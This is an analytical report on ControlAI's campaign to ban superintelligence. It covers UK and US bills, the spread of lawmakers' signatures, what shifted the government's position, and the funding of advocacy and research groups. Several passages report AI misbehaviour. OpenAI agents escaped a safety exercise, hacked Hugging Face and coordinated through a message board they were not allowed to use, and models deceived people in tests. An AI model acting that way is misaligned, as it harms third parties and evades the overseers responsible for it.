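The British letter of September 2026 is still the best test of a stronger request, because it backed a specific bill. Together with the Canadian list, it shows that a fair number of lawmakers will publicly support a ban. The low rate of individual signatures in Canada may mean that a ban deters more people than regulation does, but the list is too new to tell.

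### Washington

By May 2026 ControlAI had briefed 18 members of the US Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, roughly one in six. Meeting staff is more worthwhile in Congress than in the UK Parliament because a member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, far more than a British MP has, and some of them specialise in legislation.

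The evaluation doesn't record what ControlAI asked these offices to do, or how many agreed. President Trump is a serious obstacle to the American ban and the treaty that Miotti has called for. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

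### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Like ControlAI's draft bill in Britain, it would make developing superintelligence a crime. It would go further by pausing all of the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

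| | ControlAI's UK draft bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| Precursors | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology, automated AI research | Helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, modifying itself |
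| Other advanced AI | No general pause and no licences | Paused at first, then subject to approval |
| Regulator | The Home Secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | The "corporate death penalty" |

The American definition covers far more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to artificial general intelligence than to ControlAI's idea of a system that could overpower a state. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models of late 2026 already qualify. Leading models had also deceived people in tests before the bill existed,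 so the bill's ban on deception as a precursor could also cover them unless the final rules were narrow.

The American approval process resembles the licences in *A Narrow Path*, but ControlAI left those licences out of its British draft. Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban. The American bill would also make it national policy to use export controls for that purpose. The United States has much more power than Britain to do this because the leading AI chip designers are American.

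The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Some people who fear superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar said others had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it will accept.

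### The AI Kill Switch Act

Steinhauser did support a narrower bill that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could also go to court, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order.

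Under the British kill-switch amendment, NC12, a minister could have acted on a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale harm, while the American Secretary would have to find that an incident had already happened. However, an AI changing its own safety restrictions without permission would count as an incident even if it did no damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act quite early. The American bill would also make companies build the means of shutting a system down, which a minister's order can't create in the middle of an emergency.

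The biggest weakness of Lieu's bill is an exception for testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes over a thousand agents escaping during a safety exercise and hacking the firm to find answers to their assignment. Lieu presents his bill as a response to this attack. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the attack did. The government could reply that the test ended once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill's wording needs to settle this, since laboratories usually test their most dangerous systems before selling them. A start-up that built a superintelligence before it had any revenue would also fall outside the bill.

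### Did ControlAI have a hand in either bill?

ControlAI and several other groups endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters and quotes Leahy calling the bill "a great step in the right direction", but it doesn't show that ControlAI proposed or drafted the bill. Lieu also didn't need ControlAI to interest him in the subject. According to lgonza's evaluation, when the British campaign began he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

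There is no such evidence for the Sanders–Casar bill. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent cases of AI systems escaping control and companies' broken promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. It doesn't mention ControlAI. The supporters named in the ABC News report work for AI companies. ControlAI may have briefed either sponsor's office, since it met staff at more than 90 offices, but nobody has published a list of them.

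Sobel's bill, which ControlAI did draft, restricts precursors to superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar's American bill does. People worried about superintelligence had been discussing such limits for years, so this similarity doesn't show that one bill came from the other. Sanders and Casar also announced their bill five days before Sobel introduced his.

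## How much of this can be credited to the campaign?

ControlAI is responsible for most of the signatures on its statement and played a direct part in several debates and in Sobel's bill. There is much less evidence that it changed the government's view of AI, and Parliament has passed no law that the campaign could take credit for. Burnham's warnings in November 2026 followed a serious incident at OpenAI, a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI). Any of these could have alarmed him without a campaign.

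The only detailed attempt to measure the campaign's success is lgonza's evaluation on the EA Forum, which has figures up to 5 May 2026. Its data support a more modest conclusion than the ones it draws. The evaluation concludes that ControlAI's work with British lawmakers is among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns in recent British politics, and that more funding for this work would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

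### Eight other campaigns

The evaluation's authors disclosed that their volunteer group, Torchbearer Community, works with ControlAI, but the two groups are closer than the disclosure suggests. Torchbearer Community says it built MicroCommit, a website that gives volunteers small campaigning tasks, and reports 140,000 messages to lawmakers sent "along with ControlAI". The evaluation lists MicroCommit among ControlAI's own efforts to build public support, so the authors were partly assessing their own group's work. They took their figures on ControlAI from its impact report, website and staff.

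They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size, political setting and how much each asked of politicians. Zero Hour has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaigned from 2005 for a climate change law. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised Conservative MPs for and against climate policies, respectively. Results UK, a charity, has lobbied on international development since 1986.

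The other two campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's because they didn't recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters before the 2024 election.

None of the eight was about AI. All are well known and fairly successful, which makes this a demanding comparison. But it was also meant to give a rough idea of how fast such coalitions normally form, which a list of successes can't provide.

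The evaluation's figures give these rates for the campaigns that recruited parliamentarians:

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
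| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

### Was ControlAI faster and more efficient?

ControlAI and Zero Hour both gained MPs' support at a rate of about 35 a year. ControlAI won about 46 MPs in 16 months, and Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge was two and a half times as fast, winning 87 MPs in one year. Counting all supporters, ControlAI gained names about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but a quarter of its signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's 246 supporters are all MPs or peers.

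The Big Ask probably gained MPs' support even faster. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of petition for MPs that lapses when the parliamentary session ends. If they all signed the same motion, they did so within about 18 months, or roughly 275 a year. However, signing a motion is easy, and around 200,000 people wrote letters for the campaign.

The evaluation's figures don't support its further claim that ControlAI won more endorsements per parliamentary staff member than Zero Hour did. ControlAI's rate was about 31 a year, or 23 at Westminster, while Zero Hour's was between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had one or two parliamentary staff. This comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because Zero Hour also relied on volunteers and more than 75,000 registered supporters. If we count all staff, ControlAI gained six to ten lawmakers per person per year, compared with about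 three for Zero Hour but 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge.

ControlAI's rate also depends on when the campaign began. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024. Counting from September makes the period 20 months and lowers the rate to 75 names a year, or 25 per adviser. A new campaign also usually adds names faster than an older one's long-term average, because it can still approach the people who are easiest to persuade.

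There is a similar problem with the evaluation's smaller claim that ControlAI has signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the Palestine campaign's 6.8% of councillors. The 8.9% figure implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of Westminster alone, but the 125 signatories include members of the devolved legislatures. The share is about 7.4% if the total includes those legislatures too, and 6.6% if both signatories and total are limited to Westminster.

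According to the evaluation, the comparison understates ControlAI's success because every other campaign began with at least one advantage that ControlAI lacked, such as founders with political contacts, celebrity support or a sympathetic public. ControlAI did start with few contacts and an unfamiliar subject, but it could quote a manifesto promise from the governing party and a warning about extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. Its own 2023 poll had also found majority support for a ban on AI smarter than humans. The evaluation's limitations section adds that ControlAI knew the subject well, was based in London and had refined its message over several campaigns.

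ControlAI built a cross-party list quickly with about three advisers, but other campaigns have matched or beaten its speed and efficiency. The claim about cost-effectiveness is unsupported, because the evaluation doesn't report what ControlAI spent or compare the campaign with other ways of reducing the risk from AI.

The evaluation invited criticism, but nobody had commented on it by early June 2026. Under another post, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a commenter was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes but thought it was still unclear whether calling for an international moratorium works better than building support for AISI and better testing. The evaluation doesn't settle this, because it doesn't look at anyone else working on AI. In another online discussion, a reader asked ControlAI how well a third, fourth or fifth adviser in the United States would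 do at getting meetings. ControlAI replied that each would probably do at least as well as the current staff had at the same stage. That may be right about meetings, but the British list grew more slowly in early 2026 than in late 2025, even with experienced advisers.

### What does a signature commit a lawmaker to?

Signing the campaign statement doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a bill, speak in a debate or oppose their party. *New to TheyWorkForYou*, an article by mySociety, the charity behind a website that tracks MPs, mentions signalling to constituents as one reason for MPs to sign open letters. An MP who signs for that reason gets what they wanted as soon as their name appears.

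Signatories also want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Baroness Berger, the peer leading the campaign. She said success would mean "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. She complained that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models and needs to make AI development a priority to keep "even a tiny stake" in it. She also called global regulation an urgent goal, but the interview doesn't quote her asking for a ban.

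These aims are compatible with the campaign statement, which is positive about specialised AI, but less so with ControlAI's draft bill. If Britain tried to build general-purpose models that could compete with American ones, its developers would soon be constrained by the bill's restrictions on hacking skills and automated research.

Other supporters are further from ControlAI's argument. ControlAI's page for the statement lists Baroness Kidron as a supporter, but she is more worried about systems that nobody is responsible for than about AI becoming clever. Anneliese Dodds, also listed there, has asked for compulsory tests before release, while Ben Lake wants a ban. In December 2025, Sobel himself cited the statement in a LabourList article to support an AI bill that would let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive".

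A minister therefore can't treat 125 signatures as 125 votes for a ban. A law requiring companies to submit their most powerful models for testing would probably satisfy many signatories, and ControlAI might then find it harder to keep them united. The September letter in support of Sobel's bill is a firmer commitment.

### Who caused the signatures and the debates?

ControlAI wrote the statement, asked lawmakers to sign it and collected the names, so it can take nearly all the credit for the list, but less for the opinions behind it. Lord Clement-Jones had worked on AI policy for years, and Viscount Camrose used to be the minister for AI. García Martínez began by looking for people like them, who were already interested. Their signatures may have recorded views they already held.

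The evaluation acknowledges that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway. It argues that ControlAI must still have been the main cause, because Britain was the only country where so many lawmakers had spoken out about extinction. But Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit and set up AISI, and its governing party had promised a law. The Canadian campaign is better evidence, because Canada had fewer of those advantages and 33 of its lawmakers still backed a ban within about a year of ControlAI's arrival.

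There is also good evidence that ControlAI contributed to several events in Parliament. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt both thanked ControlAI in the debates they opened in January 2026. According to lgonza's evaluation, Sobel drafted the kill-switch amendment with ControlAI's input and put it forward with 11 co-sponsors on 18 March. Part of the amendment looks like ControlAI's work, because it would have required the minister to report on the causes of AI emergencies and consider superintelligence as one of them. lgonza says this was the first time Parliament had considered such powers, but also says the House hadn't considered the amendment yet.

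ControlAI's contribution to Sobel's bill was larger. A backbencher has no team of lawyers to write a long criminal statute, and ControlAI supplied one. Sobel might have called for a ban without ControlAI's help, but his proposal probably wouldn't have been so detailed. ControlAI also published the letter of 11 September that supported the bill.

Much of Parliament's interest in AI regulation had sources other than ControlAI's campaign. PauseAI helped Iqbal Mohamed prepare for the December 2025 debate, and Lord Holmes had been promoting his own AI bill since 2023. In February 2026 a group of MPs asked the government for "strong AI regulation" because Grok, the chatbot on X, could make sexualised images. In their letter, published by TheyWorkForYou (2026), they argued that closing the gaps requires legislation "focussed wholly on artificial intelligence". This is much the same request as in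 the last sentence of ControlAI's statement, but the MPs made it for a reason unrelated to superintelligence.

### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a message board they weren't supposed to use. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice, and by then somebody had already told the FBI. Another company, Modal, knew of attempts to break into its customers' accounts. OpenAI said it expected incidents like this to become more common as models got better at hacking.

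The incident gave politicians an example of the danger ControlAI had been describing to them for almost two years. Berger told Ahmed she couldn't believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. Sobel mentioned OpenAI near the start of his PoliticsHome article calling for a ban on superintelligence.

It also reached people through official channels. Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Onwurah chairs the Commons science committee, so she would very likely have asked about the incident even if ControlAI had never existed.

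But ControlAI had already drafted a bill by April 2026, so Sobel could propose a law soon after the incident made the danger easier to explain. The campaign and the incident probably had more effect together than either would have had alone, because the incident made the bill seem less speculative and the campaign had led more MPs to think of banning superintelligence as the response.

### What changed the government's position?

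The timing suggests that the campaign was not the main cause. ControlAI's list grew fastest in late 2025, but Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that when it passed 100 names that December, the government still said existing rules were sufficient. Ministers gave similar answers for months afterwards. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July 2026, according to The Straits Times.

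A lot happened in those months, and ControlAI had a known part in only some of it:

| 2026 | Event | ControlAI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| July | Burnham becomes Prime Minister and gives the AI minister a place in Cabinet | None |
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| 4 September | Onwurah asks whether voluntary commitments are enough | None |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his bill | Wrote the draft |
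| 9 September | MPs question Burnham after warnings from Anthropic researchers | None |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back the bill | Published their letter |
| November | An attack forces services at the work and pensions ministry offline | None |
| 29 November | AISI's directors write to Burnham about the risks | None |

The warnings of 9 September came from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying the race to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also mentions a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about that report in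 the Commons, and Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security.

The researchers' warnings also led the former minister Darren Jones to write to Burnham, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He wanted a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and said this would not be a ban on innovation. A politician could therefore come to see superintelligence as an urgent problem without ControlAI, and want countries to develop it carefully instead of prohibiting it.

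People at other companies were worried too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies wrote an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Burnham later expressed a similar worry about AI improving itself.

Even so, Burnham's government hadn't settled its position a month after Sobel's bill and the letter of 11 September. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers in early October struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham's much stronger statement came almost eight weeks later.

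By then Burnham had received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He read part of the letter's conclusion to the committee of MPs questioning him. He also cited the attack on the work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI had assisted, and said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

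AISI had long had a more direct route to the Prime Minister than any campaigner. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser when it published its first major report on AI trends, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The official statement from the Prime Minister's Office credits AISI and the heads of the AI companies and doesn't mention ControlAI. The omission alone proves little, because prime ministers rarely thank the people who lobby them. Burnham's proposals are better evidence. He adopted neither of ControlAI's most distinctive ideas, which are a ban on superintelligence and legal limits on its precursors. He did raise the concern about self-improving AI and call for independent checks, but AISI and many of the companies' own staff shared that concern, and AISI already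 tests models independently.

ControlAI's best claim to credit is for Burnham's promise to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The letter of 11 September had asked him to do this, and Sobel, who was working closely with ControlAI, had made a similar request in July. But Jones had asked for a treaty two days before the letter, and a Prime Minister who was worried about AI and about to chair the G20 might well have thought of it himself.

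ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented its draft bill there, but before Burnham took over. Some officials may have stayed on and remembered the argument, and ControlAI may have briefed his new advisers since, but neither ControlAI nor the government has published evidence of either. The campaign probably made it easier for Burnham to talk about losing control of AI, since politicians from every large party were already doing so. On the available evidence, AISI, the companies' own warnings and the attacks did more to convince him that the danger was urgent.

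### Whom do ministers meet?

According to the evaluation, ControlAI achieved its results against a much better-resourced opponent. Official records from October 2024 to December 2025 show that ministers met the AI industry about AI at least 530 times and ControlAI about once. At the technology department, the industry had 314 of the 350 meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups together by the evaluation's count, though its totals imply 36. Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used three each.

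The paper acknowledges that it compares different things, because companies mostly lobby ministers and ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers. It adds that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't by itself prove undue influence. The records leave out meetings with MPs and special advisers, as well as informal contact. They also stop in December 2025, so they miss the last months in which ControlAI was collecting its 125 signatures.

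A count of meetings doesn't show what anyone said in them. A company that wants to build a data centre in Wales may have no view on superintelligence. The industry doesn't always argue against ControlAI's case. Burnham's office cited his conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a reason for his concern in November. The industry's access to ministers may have helped spread ControlAI's warning, even though the same companies would oppose many of ControlAI's proposals.

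Companies can also gain influence by hiring people who know the government. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Counts of ministerial meetings leave out the knowledge and contacts such a person brings.

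### From signatures to a law

ControlAI's campaign hasn't yet changed the law. The government opposes Sobel's bill and hasn't adopted the shutdown power he proposed in March. According to the evaluation, many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and getting a law passed.

The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law two years later. The evaluation presents ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months as a similar milestone to that announcement, but a government bill is a much bigger achievement because the government can normally get its own bills through the Commons. In the summer of 2026, 18 months into ControlAI's campaign, ministers hadn't published a consultation on the law they had promised.

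The Big Ask had signed up 64% of MPs, while ControlAI had about 7% in May 2026. The Big Ask also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and asked for action on a danger that most politicians already recognised. According to the evaluation, public support of this kind may be necessary to win a law, and ControlAI is trying to build it through online creators, journalists and local groups.

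## How do its money and methods differ from a research organisation's?

ControlAI doesn't publish its income, its spending or a list of its donors. Journalists have named one backer, Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, without giving an amount or a date. Some research organisations in the same field disclose every large gift. They also hire different kinds of people than ControlAI does, and many need AI companies to let them examine new models.

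### Who pays for ControlAI?

TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), which draws on a Guardian investigation, describes ControlAI as "backed by big names in the business" but names only Tallinn. He gives away much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose published list of grants from 2021 to 2026 doesn't include ControlAI. If he has funded ControlAI, he presumably did so directly or through another organisation.

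The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports campaigners. Its 2026 round, which it expects to total $63.64 million, includes about $1.5 million for PauseAI's global organisation. Two thirds of that came from Tallinn and the rest from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety received about $3.8 million between 2023 and 2025.

Tallinn also has ties to the companies ControlAI wants to restrain. He led an early investment in Anthropic in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as a supporter of a research fund worth more than $10 million. These ties do not appear to have softened the campaign, since ControlAI's staff openly criticise Anthropic.

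Official filings add little about ControlAI's funding. Almost all the gifts recorded in the German lobby register came from ControlAI's British company, so the register doesn't identify the original donors. That company must file accounts in Britain, but a small company can leave out its income and spending and doesn't have to name donors. The American body must make its tax return public but can withhold donors' names. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, a machine-compiled profile, reports that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025. Nobody has confirmed that figure or whether it was reached.

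A rough calculation suggests that ControlAI spends a few million dollars a year. It had up to 15 staff in early 2026, who would cost $1.5 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. It also says people in the US have seen its messages about 200 million times. At a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand views, that would have cost $1.8 million, though some views were free. The total is about $3.3 million before legal fees, travel and video sponsorship. In his impact report, Andrea Miotti says only that the budget is small "compared to the scale of the problem".

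ControlAI's secrecy about its donors is awkward because it accuses the effective altruism movement's main funder of letting a few unelected people make a decision that belongs to everyone. ControlAI's staff may well make their own decisions, but outsiders can't check whether donors influence them. ControlAI hasn't given a reason for the secrecy, though donors might have good reasons for wanting privacy, such as avoiding attacks from the AI industry.

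Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists each large donor in *Our funding*, with the date and amount. One entry is a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the funder that ControlAI criticises.

### What would more money buy?

The fullest account of ControlAI's spending plans is *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 funding appeal by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. They ask for far more than ControlAI can have been spending. They call the $50 million a very rough estimate and say they could need anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

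| | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates briefing the US Congress | About 18 | Two or three times as many |
| Marketing staff | About 6, paid $100,000–200,000 | About 20, paid $200,000–400,000 |
| Outreach to journalists and other public figures | One team, for English-speaking countries | Several specialist teams, working in more regions |
| Authors' estimate of the chance of an international ban | About 10% | About 30% |

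The smaller budget would also more than triple the British work and pay for teams as large as Britain's current one in every other G7 country. Policy researchers and parliamentary lawyers would draft bills to suit each country, as they did for Britain.

About $16 million would go on advertising. Miotti and colleagues expect this to produce around 2 billion views in the United States, which is roughly what $16 million buys at $9 per thousand. But they assume in a footnote that only 60% of the advertising money would be spent there. If that applies to the $16 million, they would get about 1.1 billion American views, or four per adult. Their own rule of thumb is that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so the campaign would probably concentrate on a small part of the population, such as the 10% of adults most likely to respond.

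The adverts would ask people to contact their representatives. When ControlAI emails its subscribers such a request, about 2% respond. If the mailing list grew from 180,000 people to 2 million, as ControlAI hopes, each email would produce about 40,000 responses at that rate, up from 3,600. The rate would probably fall, because people who sign up after seeing an advert are likely to be less committed than those who found the campaign themselves.

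ControlAI expects to succeed with less money than other big campaigns because almost nobody wants to die. It argues that American campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other. But most opponents of a ban think the danger is small, or that a rival country will build superintelligence anyway. ControlAI would have to persuade them otherwise before it could benefit from their wish to survive.

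The estimate of a 10% chance drew the most criticism. The appeal first appeared on the discussion site LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One reader called the title clickbait, because the only support for the number was a footnote saying it came mostly from "gut feeling". Another asked for any record of successful forecasts. An author replied that two of them had separately guessed similar figures, and they changed the title.

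The footnote lists six things that would have to go right, including keeping a good internal culture during very fast growth, making superintelligence a top-ten political issue in the US and two or three other major countries, and getting a ban that China either joins or can be deterred from breaking. For the overall chance to be 10%, each step would need a probability of about 68% on average, assuming the earlier ones had happened. That seems very high for the last two. The author who replied had tried to estimate each step's probability but gave up because adding more steps can make the overall chance as low as one likes. That is a real problem with the method, but it doesn't make the original guess more reliable.

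### What does a signature cost?

ControlAI's staffing figures allow an estimate of the time spent per signatory, though its accounts don't allow a proper estimate of the money. Three advisers working for 16 months put in four years of work. At about 220 working days a year, that is 880 days for 125 signatories, or about seven days each. At the assumed salary of $100,000, each signature would have cost about $3,200 in pay.

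The full cost would be higher, because the calculation leaves out managers, office costs, polls and the website that helped voters write to their MPs. But the advisers also spent some of their time on debates and the kill-switch amendment rather than signatures.

### Why isn't ControlAI a charity?

In England and Wales, a charity can campaign to change the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but changing the law can't be the purpose itself. ControlAI exists to get superintelligence prohibited, so it would have trouble qualifying as a charity. A body that mainly did research and public education about AI could register as one and still lobby for particular laws, as long as it stayed out of party politics.

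In return for this freedom, ControlAI gives up the tax relief that charities get on donations. If a British taxpayer gives £100,000 to a charity, the charity can usually claim another £25,000 from the government, whereas ControlAI would get only the £100,000.

American law limits how much a charity can lobby. Donors to a 501(c)(3), the usual category for charities and research bodies, can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Many 501(c)(3)s choose to follow a set limit on lobbying spending, which is never more than $1 million a year. ControlAI's 18 planned advocates in Congress would probably cost more than that in salaries alone. As a 501(c)(4), it can spend as much as it likes on lobbying for its cause, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. The Center for AI Safety has one organisation of each kind, so that donors can support its research and its lobbying separately.

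ControlAI told potential donors in April 2026 that it wasn't set up to take gifts below $100,000. One LessWrong reader thought this was a mistake for anyone trying to build a mass movement, and suggested finding hundreds of thousands of people to give $10 or $20 a month. A hundred thousand people giving $10 a month would raise $12 million a year, but that would take half of ControlAI's mailing list, which is probably unrealistic for now. Even a few thousand small donors, though, would make the campaign less dependent on rich ones.

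Britain's lobbying rules require very little of this to be disclosed. The official register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client. ControlAI's advisers don't have to register because they are its own employees, and neither do the AI companies' in-house teams, as lgonza points out. Even a consultant wouldn't have to register if they met only backbenchers. Germany's register does cover in-house staff, so the public can find out more about who funds ControlAI's small German campaign than about who funds its much larger British one.

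### How do Conjecture and METR work?

Conjecture and METR both tried to make AI safer by technical means. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

| | ControlAI | Conjecture | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Large gifts, mostly from unnamed donors | Investors, then some customers | Grants and donations |
| Main staff | Policy advisers and campaigners | Engineers and AI researchers | Engineers and AI researchers |
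| Product | Briefings, adverts and draft laws | Software designed to be controllable | Tests and measurements of AI models |
| Success | Signatures, public statements and laws | Software that works and sells | Accurate results that other people use |
| Access to AI companies | Not needed | Could use their models as a customer | Needed to test unreleased models |

METR's funding is easier to trace. It began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that team $3.2 million in a 2023 round. The fund's later grants to METR were $204,000 in 2024, up to $548,000 in 2025 and up to $2.2 million in 2026. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its tests, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Conjecture had investors who expected a return, so it had to find a product people would buy.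 It began to wind down in March 2026.

ControlAI can hire people a research organisation couldn't use. Miotti and colleagues describe their staff as "remarkably junior" and compare their method to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from one step to the next. They argue that ControlAI can give a new graduate one of these numbers and tell them to increase it. METR can't work this way because designing a fair test for a model that may be hiding its abilities takes specialist knowledge.

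ControlAI counts a lawmaker's public statement as a success only if it mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI had briefed that person first. It considers it a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns about job losses or autonomous weapons. Miotti and colleagues say there is "no danger" that people working to these metrics will fool themselves about their progress. That is too confident, since a lawmaker who speaks after a briefing may have planned to do so anyway. When a LessWrong reader asked how ControlAI stops its staff from chasing numbers for their own sake, an author replied that ControlAI had changed its goals before and had already added harder ones.

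METR's best-known measure is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Other researchers can criticise the choice of tasks or run similar tests themselves. If METR made a serious mistake, it could lose the trust of the companies and governments that use its results. A mistake that made a model look safer than it was could also encourage a company to release the model.

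ControlAI's main claim is harder to disprove because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Its timeline is more vulnerable, because ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If nothing like it has appeared by then, some of the lawmakers who signed may feel misled. ControlAI would not have been strictly wrong, since it said only "could", but the signatories' opponents might still attack them for signing.

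### What can a campaigner say that a tester can't?

METR needs AI companies' cooperation to see their models before release, so it would find it hard to campaign for a ban on those models. ControlAI has no such relationship to protect, so it can ask for criminal penalties and name the companies it distrusts. A minister who ignores ControlAI also can't cite a friendly arrangement between it and a laboratory as proof that ControlAI is satisfied.

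But a campaign also has more reason to exaggerate. Miotti and colleagues write that experts "can truly form a consensus" on only one way to avoid extinction, which is not to build superintelligence. In a footnote, they say that some experts think it could be built safely but disagree on how. The main text could easily leave a donor thinking that experts agree on a ban. A research organisation can exaggerate too, since alarming results attract grants, but other scientists are more likely to check its work.

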